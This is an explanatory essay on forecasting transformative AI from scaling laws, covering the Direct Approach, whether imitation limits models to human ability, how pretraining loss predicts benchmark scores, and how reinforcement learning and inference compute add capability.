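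Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, applied the same test in a way that avoids the problem. They asked how much human text an ideal observer needs to tell which of two models predicts it better. Here the average evidence per token is exactly the difference between the models' losses. At their 95% confidence level, the observer would need about 265 tokens of ordinary text to distinguish models whose losses differ by 0.01 nats. They note that fewer tokens would be enough if the text were more specialised. A judge of scientific papers who knows where a model is weak should also need fewer.

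### Choosing k

Barnett and Besiroglu consider the right value of k a larger uncertainty than the form of the scaling law, and say that for many tasks it can only be chosen by intuition. The length of a paper is a natural choice for science, but it may be a poor measure of the reasoning behind the paper. One reader of Barnett's post gave the example of equations that describe nature, which are very short even though finding one requires keeping many things in mind. If k should match the length of the reasoning instead, it could be far above 10,000.

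Another reader doubted that writing papers was the right task, because most science requires observing the world. Barnett had argued that a good paper, free of fraud, must come from a process that carries out every essential step of research. In reply, he said the model was meant to predict when language models could reason reliably over long sequences, and that he found it questionable to assume TAI would follow. This is a substantial concession, because the published dates are for TAI.

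Another difficulty is that the scaling law came from internet text. A model could lower its average loss by getting better at material unrelated to science, with no change in the scientific papers it writes. Barnett agreed that a scaling law for scientific text would be better but said he had no such data.

To get a better sense of k, Barnett and Besiroglu suggested studying games such as noughts and crosses, chess and Go. Forecasters could calculate the compute needed to imitate expert play over a whole game and compare it with the compute that strong programs used. This would show how loose the bound tends to be. Applying the result from Go to research would still require a judgement about how similar the two are.

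### An error in E larger than the permitted gap

The method treats the reducible loss as the KL divergence, which is correct only if E equals the true entropy of the text. Mistakes in estimating E therefore matter even though E does not appear in the formula for compute. If the architecture's floor is 0.01 nats above the entropy, a model with a reducible loss of 0.0088 has a true divergence of 0.0188, and a judge would need about 4,700 tokens to identify it instead of 10,000. More compute would not solve the problem, because the divergence could never fall below 0.01 and the judge could always succeed within about 8,800 tokens.

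An error of 0.01 is small for these fits. The refit's standard error for E is 0.03, over three times the permitted divergence in the worked case. The two published values of E differ by 0.12, or 14 times the permitted divergence. Barnett's argument that E should be close to the true entropy may well be right to within a tenth of a nat, but the worked case requires accuracy to within a few thousandths.

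The estimate also extrapolates across another seven to nine orders of magnitude of compute, and a slight bend in the curve over that range could change the answer completely. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 18 to 26 times the permitted value, and most of the training runs used for the fit were much smaller than Chinchilla. Sempere expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws would hold. He also thought texts that report new discoveries might violate the ergodic assumption, since they contain things no earlier text could have shown. Another reader of Barnett's post argued that this assumption probably makes the dates too early, because text depends on outside events that a model has no access to.

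Sempere mainly suggested listing every assumption and presenting the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. In the original post, Barnett called the method very speculative and thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting TAI, but he expected it to be better than Cotra's model even with these flaws.

### The slowdown experiment

Barnett and Besiroglu claimed, as one advantage over Cotra's model, that experiments could narrow their model's inputs by several orders of magnitude. They described an experiment to measure the slowdown, in which volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The volunteers would get plenty of practice and earn rewards for being quick and for being right about 90% of the time. The slowdown would be the number of tokens they used divided by the number an ideal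 judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different models would show whether the slowdown is really constant.

Nobody appears to have published the results of such an experiment. Epoch AI says on its page for the interactive model that there is still no reliable data on how quickly trained judges can tell real text from model text. Convergence Analysis still treated the factor as a free parameter in 2024.

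The closest evidence comes from *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), which predates the proposal. Crowdworkers and experts saw more and more of an excerpt and made a new guess each time. After 16 tokens, by far the most common answer was "possibly human". Many raters were still uncertain after 192 tokens. They also took longer to settle on "machine" than on "human". A judge who starts at even odds and updates at a constant fraction of the ideal speed should take about as long to reach either verdict, unless the two divergences are very different. The raters' early preference for "human" suggests that they started out biased toward that answer and also updated slowly.

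Besides measuring the slowdown, the proposed experiment would make the forecast less sensitive to the disputed value of E. The slowdown itself depends on E, because calculating what an ideal judge would need requires the model's KL divergence. If volunteers needed 500 tokens to identify Chinchilla, the slowdown would be about 65 with the unrounded 2022 constants and 45 with the refit. Most of the disagreement over E cancels when the forecast uses the same constants. Reaching k = 10,000 would then mean a twentyfold increase over the measured 500, so the requirement would be Chinchilla's compute times 20^p. That is about 1.5 × 10^32 FLOP with the unrounded constants and 1.2 × 10^31 with the refit, a gap of about twelvefold instead of over a hundredfold. The main remaining sources of error would be the choice of k, the exponent p, and the assumption that the curve continues.

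## Does learning from human text limit a model to human ability?

The Direct Approach estimates how well a model must predict human text before a judge can't tell its writing from a person's. Some people argue that better prediction can't take a model beyond this point, because a model that perfectly learned to imitate human text would write exactly what people write, mistakes included. A newsletter post, *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, calls this argument common, and *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* is a reply to someone who made it.

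### The argument for a cap

One version of the cap is a theorem, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved. Suppose k people answer questions, and each of them is equally likely to have answered any given one. A model that predicts their answers perfectly gives answer y to question x the average of the probabilities for the k people:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) × Σ f_i(y|x)

where f_i is the distribution of person i's answers. If the model answers by drawing from these probabilities, its expected score is the average of the k people's scores, which can't be higher than the best person's score. More data or a better architecture would not help, because the proof already allows unlimited data and any function the model might need.

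The proof depends on everyone being equally likely to answer every question, but people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 30% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 60% on an even mix. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own field, a perfect mimic of their combined answers scores 84% on the same mix, which is better than either person overall but below the 90% each specialist scores in their own field.

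The answer depends on what "superhuman" means. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) gives several definitions, from beating the average person to beating, on every question, the person who answered it best. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the weaker standards by averaging out noise and combining specialists' knowledge. Meeting the strictest standard requires more, such as filling gaps between what different people know or finding a pattern that people missed.

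### Why prediction can be harder than writing

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that the case for a human-level cap confuses writing a text with predicting it. A model in training has to predict what a person will write, which can be much harder than writing it.

His clearest example uses a hash function, which turns an input into a scrambled string and is easy to run but very hard to reverse. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the password that produced it. The page's author chose each password and then ran the function, but a model reading the page sees the hash first and has to predict the password from it. If the password is eight random lower-case letters, there are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possibilities. A model that can't reverse the hash therefore has an average loss of at least 37.6 bits per password, while one that can has a loss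 close to zero. To reach that lower loss, the model has to reverse the hash, which the page's author never needed to do.

The results section of a scientific paper poses a similar problem. The scientists found the numbers by running an experiment, but a model has to predict them from the description of the method. To do this reliably, it would have to work out how the experiment turns out.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, describes the entropy of text as the noise that remains after a model has accounted for every pattern, "including arbitrarily hard ones". The hash almost completely determines the password, so the password adds almost nothing to the entropy. But no model in a scaling-law fit can reverse good hashes, so the fitted constant E would include the password's 37.6 bits. A model that reached the actual entropy of human text would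 have to be superhuman at many things, even if it wrote like a person.

*Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) examines the gap between prediction and generation in a much simpler setting. In a series of coin tosses where each result depends slightly on the last, with odds of 55 to 45, an exact predictor must remember the last toss, which takes one bit of memory. An earlier three-state generator produces the same series with only 0.57 bits on average, and Ruebeck and colleagues found one that needs even less. This shows that prediction and generation can require different amounts of memory, but a toy process can't show how large the gap is for language.

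Readers of Yudkowsky's post mostly accepted his conclusion, but some disputed his reasoning. One objected that the difficulty of a task is a poor guide to what a system with limited resources will learn, since people would benefit from predicting lottery numbers but don't learn to. Others replied that Yudkowsky only meant that the pressure to improve doesn't stop at human level, and he agreed with that reading. Language models already beat people at next-token prediction, partly because they have better short-term memory, as *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) points out.

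Training can still give a model very little incentive to learn a rare ability. If one of these passwords appears in every million tokens, failing to predict it adds 26 nats to the total loss over those tokens, or 0.000026 nats per token. The worked example for the Direct Approach allowed a gap of 0.0088 nats per token, about 340 times as much, so a model could reach that threshold without getting any better at reversing hashes.

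### What a model represents and what it writes

Yudkowsky compares a language model to an actress who plays a less capable person. She may know exactly which mistakes that person would make and reproduce them on stage, without being prone to them herself. Similarly, a model may have to represent more than its output shows. Researchers have tested this in chess, where they can measure the quality of each move.

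In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict the next character in records of 16 million chess games, without ever showing it a board. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, identified what was on each square with 99.6% accuracy. They also distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% when the network had random weights. The model had apparently learned to estimate the players' skill because that helps to predict their next moves.

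Karvonen next added a vector for "high skill" to the model's internal activity. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the model's win rate against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The gain may have been larger after random moves because they look like the work of weak players, so the model predicts more weak moves unless something corrects its estimate of the players' skill.

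*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from Maia-2, a model that predicts which move a player of a given rating would make. The researchers chose positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. Retraining only the output layer, which turns the model's internal state into a move, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only on the model's internal states at the highest rating still reached 80.0%.

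When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it still represents much of what it needs to find the better move. However, the researchers chose positions where the model already found that move when imitating strong players, so the experiment shows hidden ability only up to those players' level.

Cunningham suggests how knowledge beyond the human level might show up, using the example of a hypothetical model that was trained on astronomical records and found a cycle no astronomer knows about. The model should answer as an astronomer would, using the human theory, when asked where Venus will be on a certain date, but it should fill in Venus's actual position when given the start of an observation log for that date. Cunningham knew of no clear case of this in 2023.

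### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could actually play better than everyone it learned from. They trained 50-million-parameter models on chess games from the website Lichess, using only players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data included the moves and the result, but not the players' ratings, the board or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish.

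The result depended on the sampling temperature, τ, which controls how strongly sampling favours the model's most likely options. Sampling usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one. At τ = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely option. At τ = 0.001, the models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% of the points. At τ = 1, neither model beat its rating cap, as the theorem predicts.

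Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as denoising. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the rest split evenly among six blunders. A model at temperature τ = 1 finds the best move 40% of the time, like the players. At τ = 0.5 it finds it 73% of the time, and as τ approaches zero it almost always does. Low temperature works like a majority vote, which removes mistakes that differ from player to player.

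The measurements fit this explanation. For the model trained on players below 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Avoiding a few serious blunders is enough to change the result of many games.

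A vote fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall for the same blunder, the model at low temperature will play it almost every time, which is worse than copying a random player. The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not play above that rating. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were too uniform. In common positions, the variety of moves fell as the rating cap rose, and stronger players may share more of their remaining mistakes.

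This explanation is plausible, but model size could also be responsible. Both successful models reached about the same level, and Karvonen's model, which also had 50 million parameters, played below the 1690 average rating of its training games. Training a larger model on the same games could help distinguish the two explanations.

Zhang and colleagues themselves say that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. In the chess example, the model can settle on a good move only if a reasonable share of players already choose it.

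### Combining what different people know

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests other ways for a model to outperform the sources of its training data. It uses text generated by simulated experts who write about fictional people and places, so the model couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere.

Denoising worked when the experts' mistakes were random. A model trained on 100 experts, each right about only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the individual experts.

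They then gave the experts different specialities. Even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model could become almost perfectly accurate if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. The example of the lawyer and the cryptographer works the same way. This mechanism fails when the people who write most about a subject are wrong about it. Cunningham gives the example of astrology, where a model that imitates the people who write most about it will answer like an astrologer.

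The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another where that founder was born, and the question asks where the company's founder was born. After training on 80,000 questions whose two facts came from the same speciality, a model correctly answered 34% of questions that combined specialities, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on which names and relations tend to occur together. Rephrasing the single facts in more ways raised this to 37%. Letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%, because the model could then recall two known facts in turn.

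These models went beyond what any one expert knew, but their answers still followed from facts the experts had written down. Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover the discovery of new skills. Research needs at least some discovery, so their results support only part of the case against a cap at human ability.

Later work has tried to get better answers from existing language models by changing the sampling method. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) explains that ordinary low-temperature sampling sharpens the probabilities of one token at a time, whereas power sampling sharpens the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and then splits evenly among six endings. The other 40% of the time, it starts with method B and always finishes the same way. Low-temperature sampling favours A, but power sampling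 favours B because B's single complete answer has a probability of 40%, compared with 10% for each answer that uses A.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found that power sampling improved a model's reasoning about as much as a leading reinforcement learning method did, with no extra training. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, then trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely, but the gains were noisy and appeared only for certain models and tasks. They concluded that power sampling is useful mainly because it finds answers to which the original model already assigned high probability. In both cases the pretraining loss stays the same while the quality of the answers changes, but neither result shows a model exceeding human ability.

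### What each answer does to a forecast

If there is a strict cap, lower loss alone will never produce superhuman work. The compute requirement for such work would be infinite, and a forecaster would have to add another source of ability, such as reinforcement learning. A cap wouldn't necessarily delay TAI, because many fast, cheap copies of a competent scientist might be transformative even if none was better than the best human scientist. The experiments suggest that any cap would be loose, since a model could make fewer slips than its sources and combine the knowledge of many specialists.

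If there is no cap, the Direct Approach's upper bound on compute could be far too high. In an earlier post, quoted in notes by the commenter Eli, Yudkowsky called exact imitation "a bigger ask than superior capability". His example was that a program that beats the Go master Shuusaku is easier to build than one whose play a scholar can't tell from Shuusaku's. Similarly, to produce a convincing page of passwords, a model that writes the hash first would have to reverse it, although this would add little to its ability to do research.

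If a model could do the necessary research with ten times the permitted divergence from human text, TAI would arrive 9 to 11 years sooner, assuming the scaling laws in the worked case and fourfold annual growth in effective compute. Nobody has measured the true factor or whether it differs between kinds of research.

Even without a cap at human ability, loss isn't a good guide to particular abilities. A model whose loss is very close to the entropy of text must be able to mimic the patterns in that text, but a moderate improvement in loss doesn't guarantee any specific ability. A fall of 0.01 nats per token could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation and common words throughout a text. The same fall could come from raising the probability of one correct token in every 460 from 1% to nearly 100%, perhaps where the text gives the result of a calculation.

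## How well loss predicts task performance before reinforcement learning, 2022 to 2026

A small fall in loss doesn't guarantee any particular ability, but models with lower loss could still tend to perform better. Starting in 2022, researchers tested this on base models, which have been pretrained but have not yet had reinforcement learning or other later training. They compared each model's loss with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers.

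### Two fits in a row

The usual way to predict a benchmark score has two stages. A forecaster trains a series of small models and fits a scaling law from compute to loss, then fits a second curve from loss to score. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing gets 25% and a perfect one gets 100%, so the second curve should level off at both ends. A common choice is the sigmoid

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

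where b is the score from guessing, a is the room above it, L₀ is the loss at the halfway point and k sets the steepness. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe how Meta used this method for its Llama 3 models. For L, Meta took the models' loss on the correct answers to the benchmark questions, not their average loss on ordinary text.

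Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. With b = 0.25, a = 0.75 and k = 10, accuracy near the sigmoid's midpoint changes by about 1.9 percentage points for every 0.01 nats of loss. If the scaling law's prediction is off by 0.03 nats, the predicted accuracy there is off by nearly 6 points, even if the sigmoid is exactly right.

Forecasters accepted this drawback because compute alone predicts model quality poorly, as the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla had shown. If models with equal loss also have equal scores, whatever their size, a forecaster can plot them all on one curve.

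### Equal loss and equal scores

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) checked this with six of Meta's OPT models, which ranged from 125 million to 175 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. Copies of each model saved throughout training answered multiple-choice questions from 74 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large public collection, after seeing two solved examples. The six models' average accuracies fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against perplexity, but not when plotted against compute. For the same compute, smaller models beat larger ones, except for the very smallest, because the large models were still far from fully trained.

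Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ran a more controlled test of whether loss predicts task performance. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a different combination of model size and amount of data. Again, among models with the same loss, size made no visible difference to scores. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and a weaker −0.80 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects.

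Both experiments kept the training text and the tokenizer the same. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 public models from different organisations without this restriction. To make the losses comparable, they measured bits per character on recent text that the models were unlikely to have seen, and gave every model the same length of context. Average score on 12 benchmarks rose almost linearly as bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight-line fit predicted a model's average score with an error of about 3 points, roughly as much as changing the prompt can shift the score.

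The strength of the correlation depended on the text used to measure compression. Huang and colleagues matched the text to the skill, using web pages for general knowledge, Python code for programming and mathematics papers for mathematics. When they compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages instead, the correlation weakened from −0.95 to −0.62. They left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models had apparently seen some benchmark questions in training and scored higher than the fit predicted. Excluding them was reasonable, but it means that scores can rise for reasons compression does not capture.

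Huang and colleagues tested the linear relation only on well-trained models that could already do the tasks, though they called it a universal principle. They also said the relation might fail for abilities that had not yet appeared.

### Thresholds in loss

Those abilities were the subject of a separate argument. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Du and colleagues found the same pattern in loss. On MMLU, on the mathematics word problems of GSM8K, and on two similar Chinese benchmarks, their models did no better than guessing until loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. Below that, scores climbed steadily. They proposed to define emergence by loss instead of size:

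normalised score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here η is the threshold, and f rises as loss falls. Since a scaling law gives the compute for any loss, a threshold in loss is also a threshold in compute.

Xia and colleagues had seen something similar on six BIG-Bench tasks, where accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8 (a loss of 2.08 nats). It probably means little that the two numbers are close, because the models had different tokenizers and training text.

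Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these sudden jumps in task performance came from how researchers scored the answers, not from sudden changes in the models. Suppose a five-token answer counts only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As loss on these tokens falls from 0.69 to 0.22 to 0.05 nats, p rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, and the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%.

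"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in task performance came from the choice of metric, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When wrong tokens were counted instead of wrong answers, the jumps became smooth improvement. Under the original strict scoring, but with many more questions, even the small models were right slightly more often than chance. In BIG-Bench, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.

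Du and colleagues disagreed with the mirage explanation. The thresholds they found on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart remained when they switched to two continuous metrics. One of these, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but they showed that this can happen without any learning. On four-option questions, a model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither uses the content of the question. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, also argued against the mirage explanation, pointing to tasks such as modular arithmetic where jumps persist.

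Strict metrics often matter most to a forecaster, because a program with one wrong line may not run and one false step invalidates a proof. If a job has 1,000 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 99% of steps right almost never finishes, one at 99.9% finishes 37% of the time, and one at 99.99% finishes 90% of the time. The explanation by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo makes such a jump predictable, but only if the forecaster can already measure the error rate per step on that job.

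### Why the right answer's probability is not enough

Tracking a model's loss on correct answers may not be enough to forecast when an ability will appear. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that this loss falls along a smooth curve, even for one of their models that never beat guessing on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explained that a multiple-choice score can still be hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 6% and 8%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer (2.8 nats, compared with 3.9) but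 chooses the wrong one.

One study of five model families and 12 benchmarks tested how the choice of metric affects the correlation between compute and a model's result on each question. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the right answer. That share fell to 40% when the probabilities were rescaled to cover only the listed options, and it fell further when answers were scored as right or wrong. Using the Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

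Xia and colleagues had also found that as models improved, they assigned higher probability to both correct and incorrect options. Accuracy rose only when those probabilities began to diverge.

### When equal loss gives unequal scores

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used over 6,000 saved models to find out what changes the relation between loss on general text and loss on benchmark answers. It followed the form

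L_test = K × (L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where the two E terms are the lowest losses a model trained on that data could reach. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or even the architecture, from a Transformer to a quite different design called Mamba, moved it only a little, and model size hardly at all. So two models trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on a test, but the same loss on different data can mean different abilities. The models they trained themselves had only about 420 million parameters, though larger public models fitted the pattern.

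Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity-capability correspondence and base their method for comparing model designs on it. They say it holds even for abilities that nobody can predict. A developer can therefore use it to predict that two models will be equally capable without knowing what either will be able to do.

A 2022 experiment suggests that loss could become a worse predictor of task performance as models approach the minimum possible loss. For *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from known rules, so they could calculate the minimum loss exactly. They trained models to fill in hidden words. On one kind of text, the minimum was 3.196 nats. A normally trained model reached 3.204, and a model trained to learn less useful features reached 3.206. They then trained a simple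 classifier on each model's internal activity to recover part of the sentence's grammar. It was right 49.2% of the time with the normally trained model and 42.3% with the other. A lookup table of the true probabilities, which has the minimum loss, gave 39.7%. Larger models also beat smaller ones at nearly the same loss, by 2 to 7 points depending on the text.

Du and colleagues replied that large language models are far from their minimum loss, and that people prompt them instead of training classifiers on them. Both points were fair for the models of 2024, but they are less reassuring for the Direct Approach, whose worked case requires a model within 0.0088 nats of the minimum loss. Liu and colleagues' models were 0.008 and 0.010 nats above their minimum loss. The text was artificial and the models were small, so this is weak evidence about real models, but it comes from the range of loss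 to which the Direct Approach extrapolates.

### How often the fits fail

Averages over many tasks hide how much predictability varies between tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good predictions for the average. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse, rose and then fell, showed no trend, or were too noisy to use.

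The text researchers use to measure loss can reverse a comparison between models. When they measured loss on C4, a collection of web text, models trained on RedPajama, another web collection, seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, than models trained on C4. The order switched when they measured loss on computer code.

Some of these failures probably result from how the experiments were run rather than from the tasks themselves. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another that used the same training text and a different test format. BoolQ showed no trend across a set of models with similar losses, but a trend emerged in a set with a wider range. The 39% figure therefore reflects common practice in the mid-2020s, and better measurement might raise it. Extrapolating from a fit to a single task is still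 risky. Averages across tasks are steadier, which is one advantage of composite indices such as the ECI.

A further problem is that benchmarks may resemble the training data more than real work does. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared four training collections with 10 benchmarks and found that every collection contained nearly all of the words in the tests. What differed was how often those words appeared. If Q(w) is the frequency of a word in the benchmark and P(w) its frequency in the training text, the mismatch is

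−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

They trained models of up to 3.4 billion parameters on these collections. On every benchmark, a closer match in word frequencies correlated with higher accuracy.

The collections differ in other ways, so Kim and colleagues also ran a test within a single one. They kept only the documents that brought its word frequencies closest to those of seven chosen benchmarks, and trained on the same number of tokens as before. Accuracy on the seven rose by about 14 points for each one-bit reduction in mismatch, but showed no consistent trend on four other benchmarks. The result shows that a developer can raise chosen scores considerably, with no general gain, by selecting text that resembles the benchmarks. It does not mean that the models had memorised the questions, and word counts are a crude measure. A curve from loss to score that fits such benchmarks may overestimate performance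 on work that people seldom write down.

### Predicting accuracy from compute directly

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, tried leaving loss out. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, in 130 experiments, and tested them on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they fitted

−ln Q = A/C^α

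where C is training compute and Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If Q is 50% and α is 0.2, for example, ten times the compute brings it to 65% and a hundred times to 76%.

They fitted this formula and three alternatives to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP, then predicted the scores of larger runs. One alternative was a more flexible direct formula whose slope can change once. The other two predicted loss first, then used it to predict scores.

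| Method | Mean relative error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple power law | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
| Direct, with one change of slope | 2.7% | 2.0 points |
| Two-stage, straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| Two-stage, sigmoid from loss to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 points |

Predicting task performance without first predicting loss cut the error by about two thirds. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors in the first stage of the two-stage method growing in the second. The first stage can also be fragile by itself. In models of 4 to 34 million parameters, Lourie, Cho and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried four combinations of training settings per size. They needed 256 combinations per size to get an accurate scaling law.

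The 2.0% figure may understate the direct method's error. Elsewhere, Krajewski and colleagues report an average error of 4.7% for the same power law, with errors of 10% on GSM8K and 13% on a harder programming test. Both averages cover all the benchmarks, so the size of the direct method's advantage is less certain than it appears from the comparison.

The largest runs used only 6.7 times as much compute as the runs in the fit. If compute grows fourfold a year, that amounts to forecasting 1.4 years ahead, whereas the Direct Approach extrapolates over seven to nine orders of magnitude. The formula is also specific to one training recipe. Training on C4 alone reduced scores on code and mathematics to chance at the same compute. A forecaster who expects better algorithms would have to refit the formula after each improvement. Loss has an advantage here because its relation to test performance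 changes little with the architecture.

### Tasks that no model has done

These results support interpolation within one family of models trained on the same kind of data. A developer who has models with higher and lower losses can predict the average score at a loss between them to within a few points, and can probably extend the curve to a training run several times larger.

A forecast of TAI must predict scores on work that every model so far has failed. The second fit cannot identify the loss at which models would start to succeed, because when all models score zero, any threshold below the lowest loss yet reached fits the data equally well. The direct method has the same limitation, since Krajewski and colleagues used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

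A small error in the loss threshold changes the forecast date much more when the threshold is low. Under the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla formula, lowering the threshold from 2.20 to 2.15 nats raises the compute requirement 2.2-fold, which delays the date by about seven months if compute grows fourfold a year. Lowering it from 1.90 to 1.85 raises the requirement 180-fold and delays the date by almost four years.

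Measuring loss on the correct answer would give an earlier signal, but it requires a written answer, which unsolved research problems don't have. A good solution could also take many forms, so a model's loss on any one of them would be weak evidence of whether it could find another.

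## Reinforcement learning and inference compute change capability at a given loss

The experiments linking loss to benchmark scores used base models, which few people use directly any more. Developers now follow pretraining with RL and let the model write out long reasoning before it answers. Both make the model more capable without changing the base model's loss.

Suppose a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts. RL rewards the successful attempts and makes similar ones more likely, so the model might later succeed 60% of the time. Alternatively, a user could run the base model 100 times, which gives an 87% chance of at least one success. RL uses the extra compute during training, while repeated attempts and longer reasoning use extra inference compute each time the model is used.

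### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

In 2023, before reasoning models existed, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated for Epoch AI how far one kind of compute can replace the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb: each technique can save about one order of magnitude of either kind, in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. Their estimates varied by technique and task:

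| Case | Extra compute | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Matching Chinchilla with a smaller model trained on more text | 100× training | 10× inference |
| Sampling more programs from AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests | about 30× inference | 10× training |
| Tasks where checking an answer is cheap and failures do little harm | 1,000,000× inference | 1,000× training |

The last row covers programs that must pass automatic tests and proofs that a computer can check. For these tasks, a developer can generate a huge number of answers and keep one that works. Villalobos and Atkinson expected only a few economically important tasks to allow this. For other tasks, they thought that combining techniques could save at most two to three orders of magnitude.

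Later reasoning models roughly fit the rule. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared how many tokens models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A model trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and one trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. The first model therefore needed 14 times as many tokens, a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude (MIRI reports 1.4). But a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the first model had about a third as many parameters, as compute-optimal training implies, it used only four or five times as much inference compute.

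### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) introduced o1, a model trained by RL to reason at length. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong high-school math students, rose steadily with the logarithm of both RL compute and thinking time. o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts.

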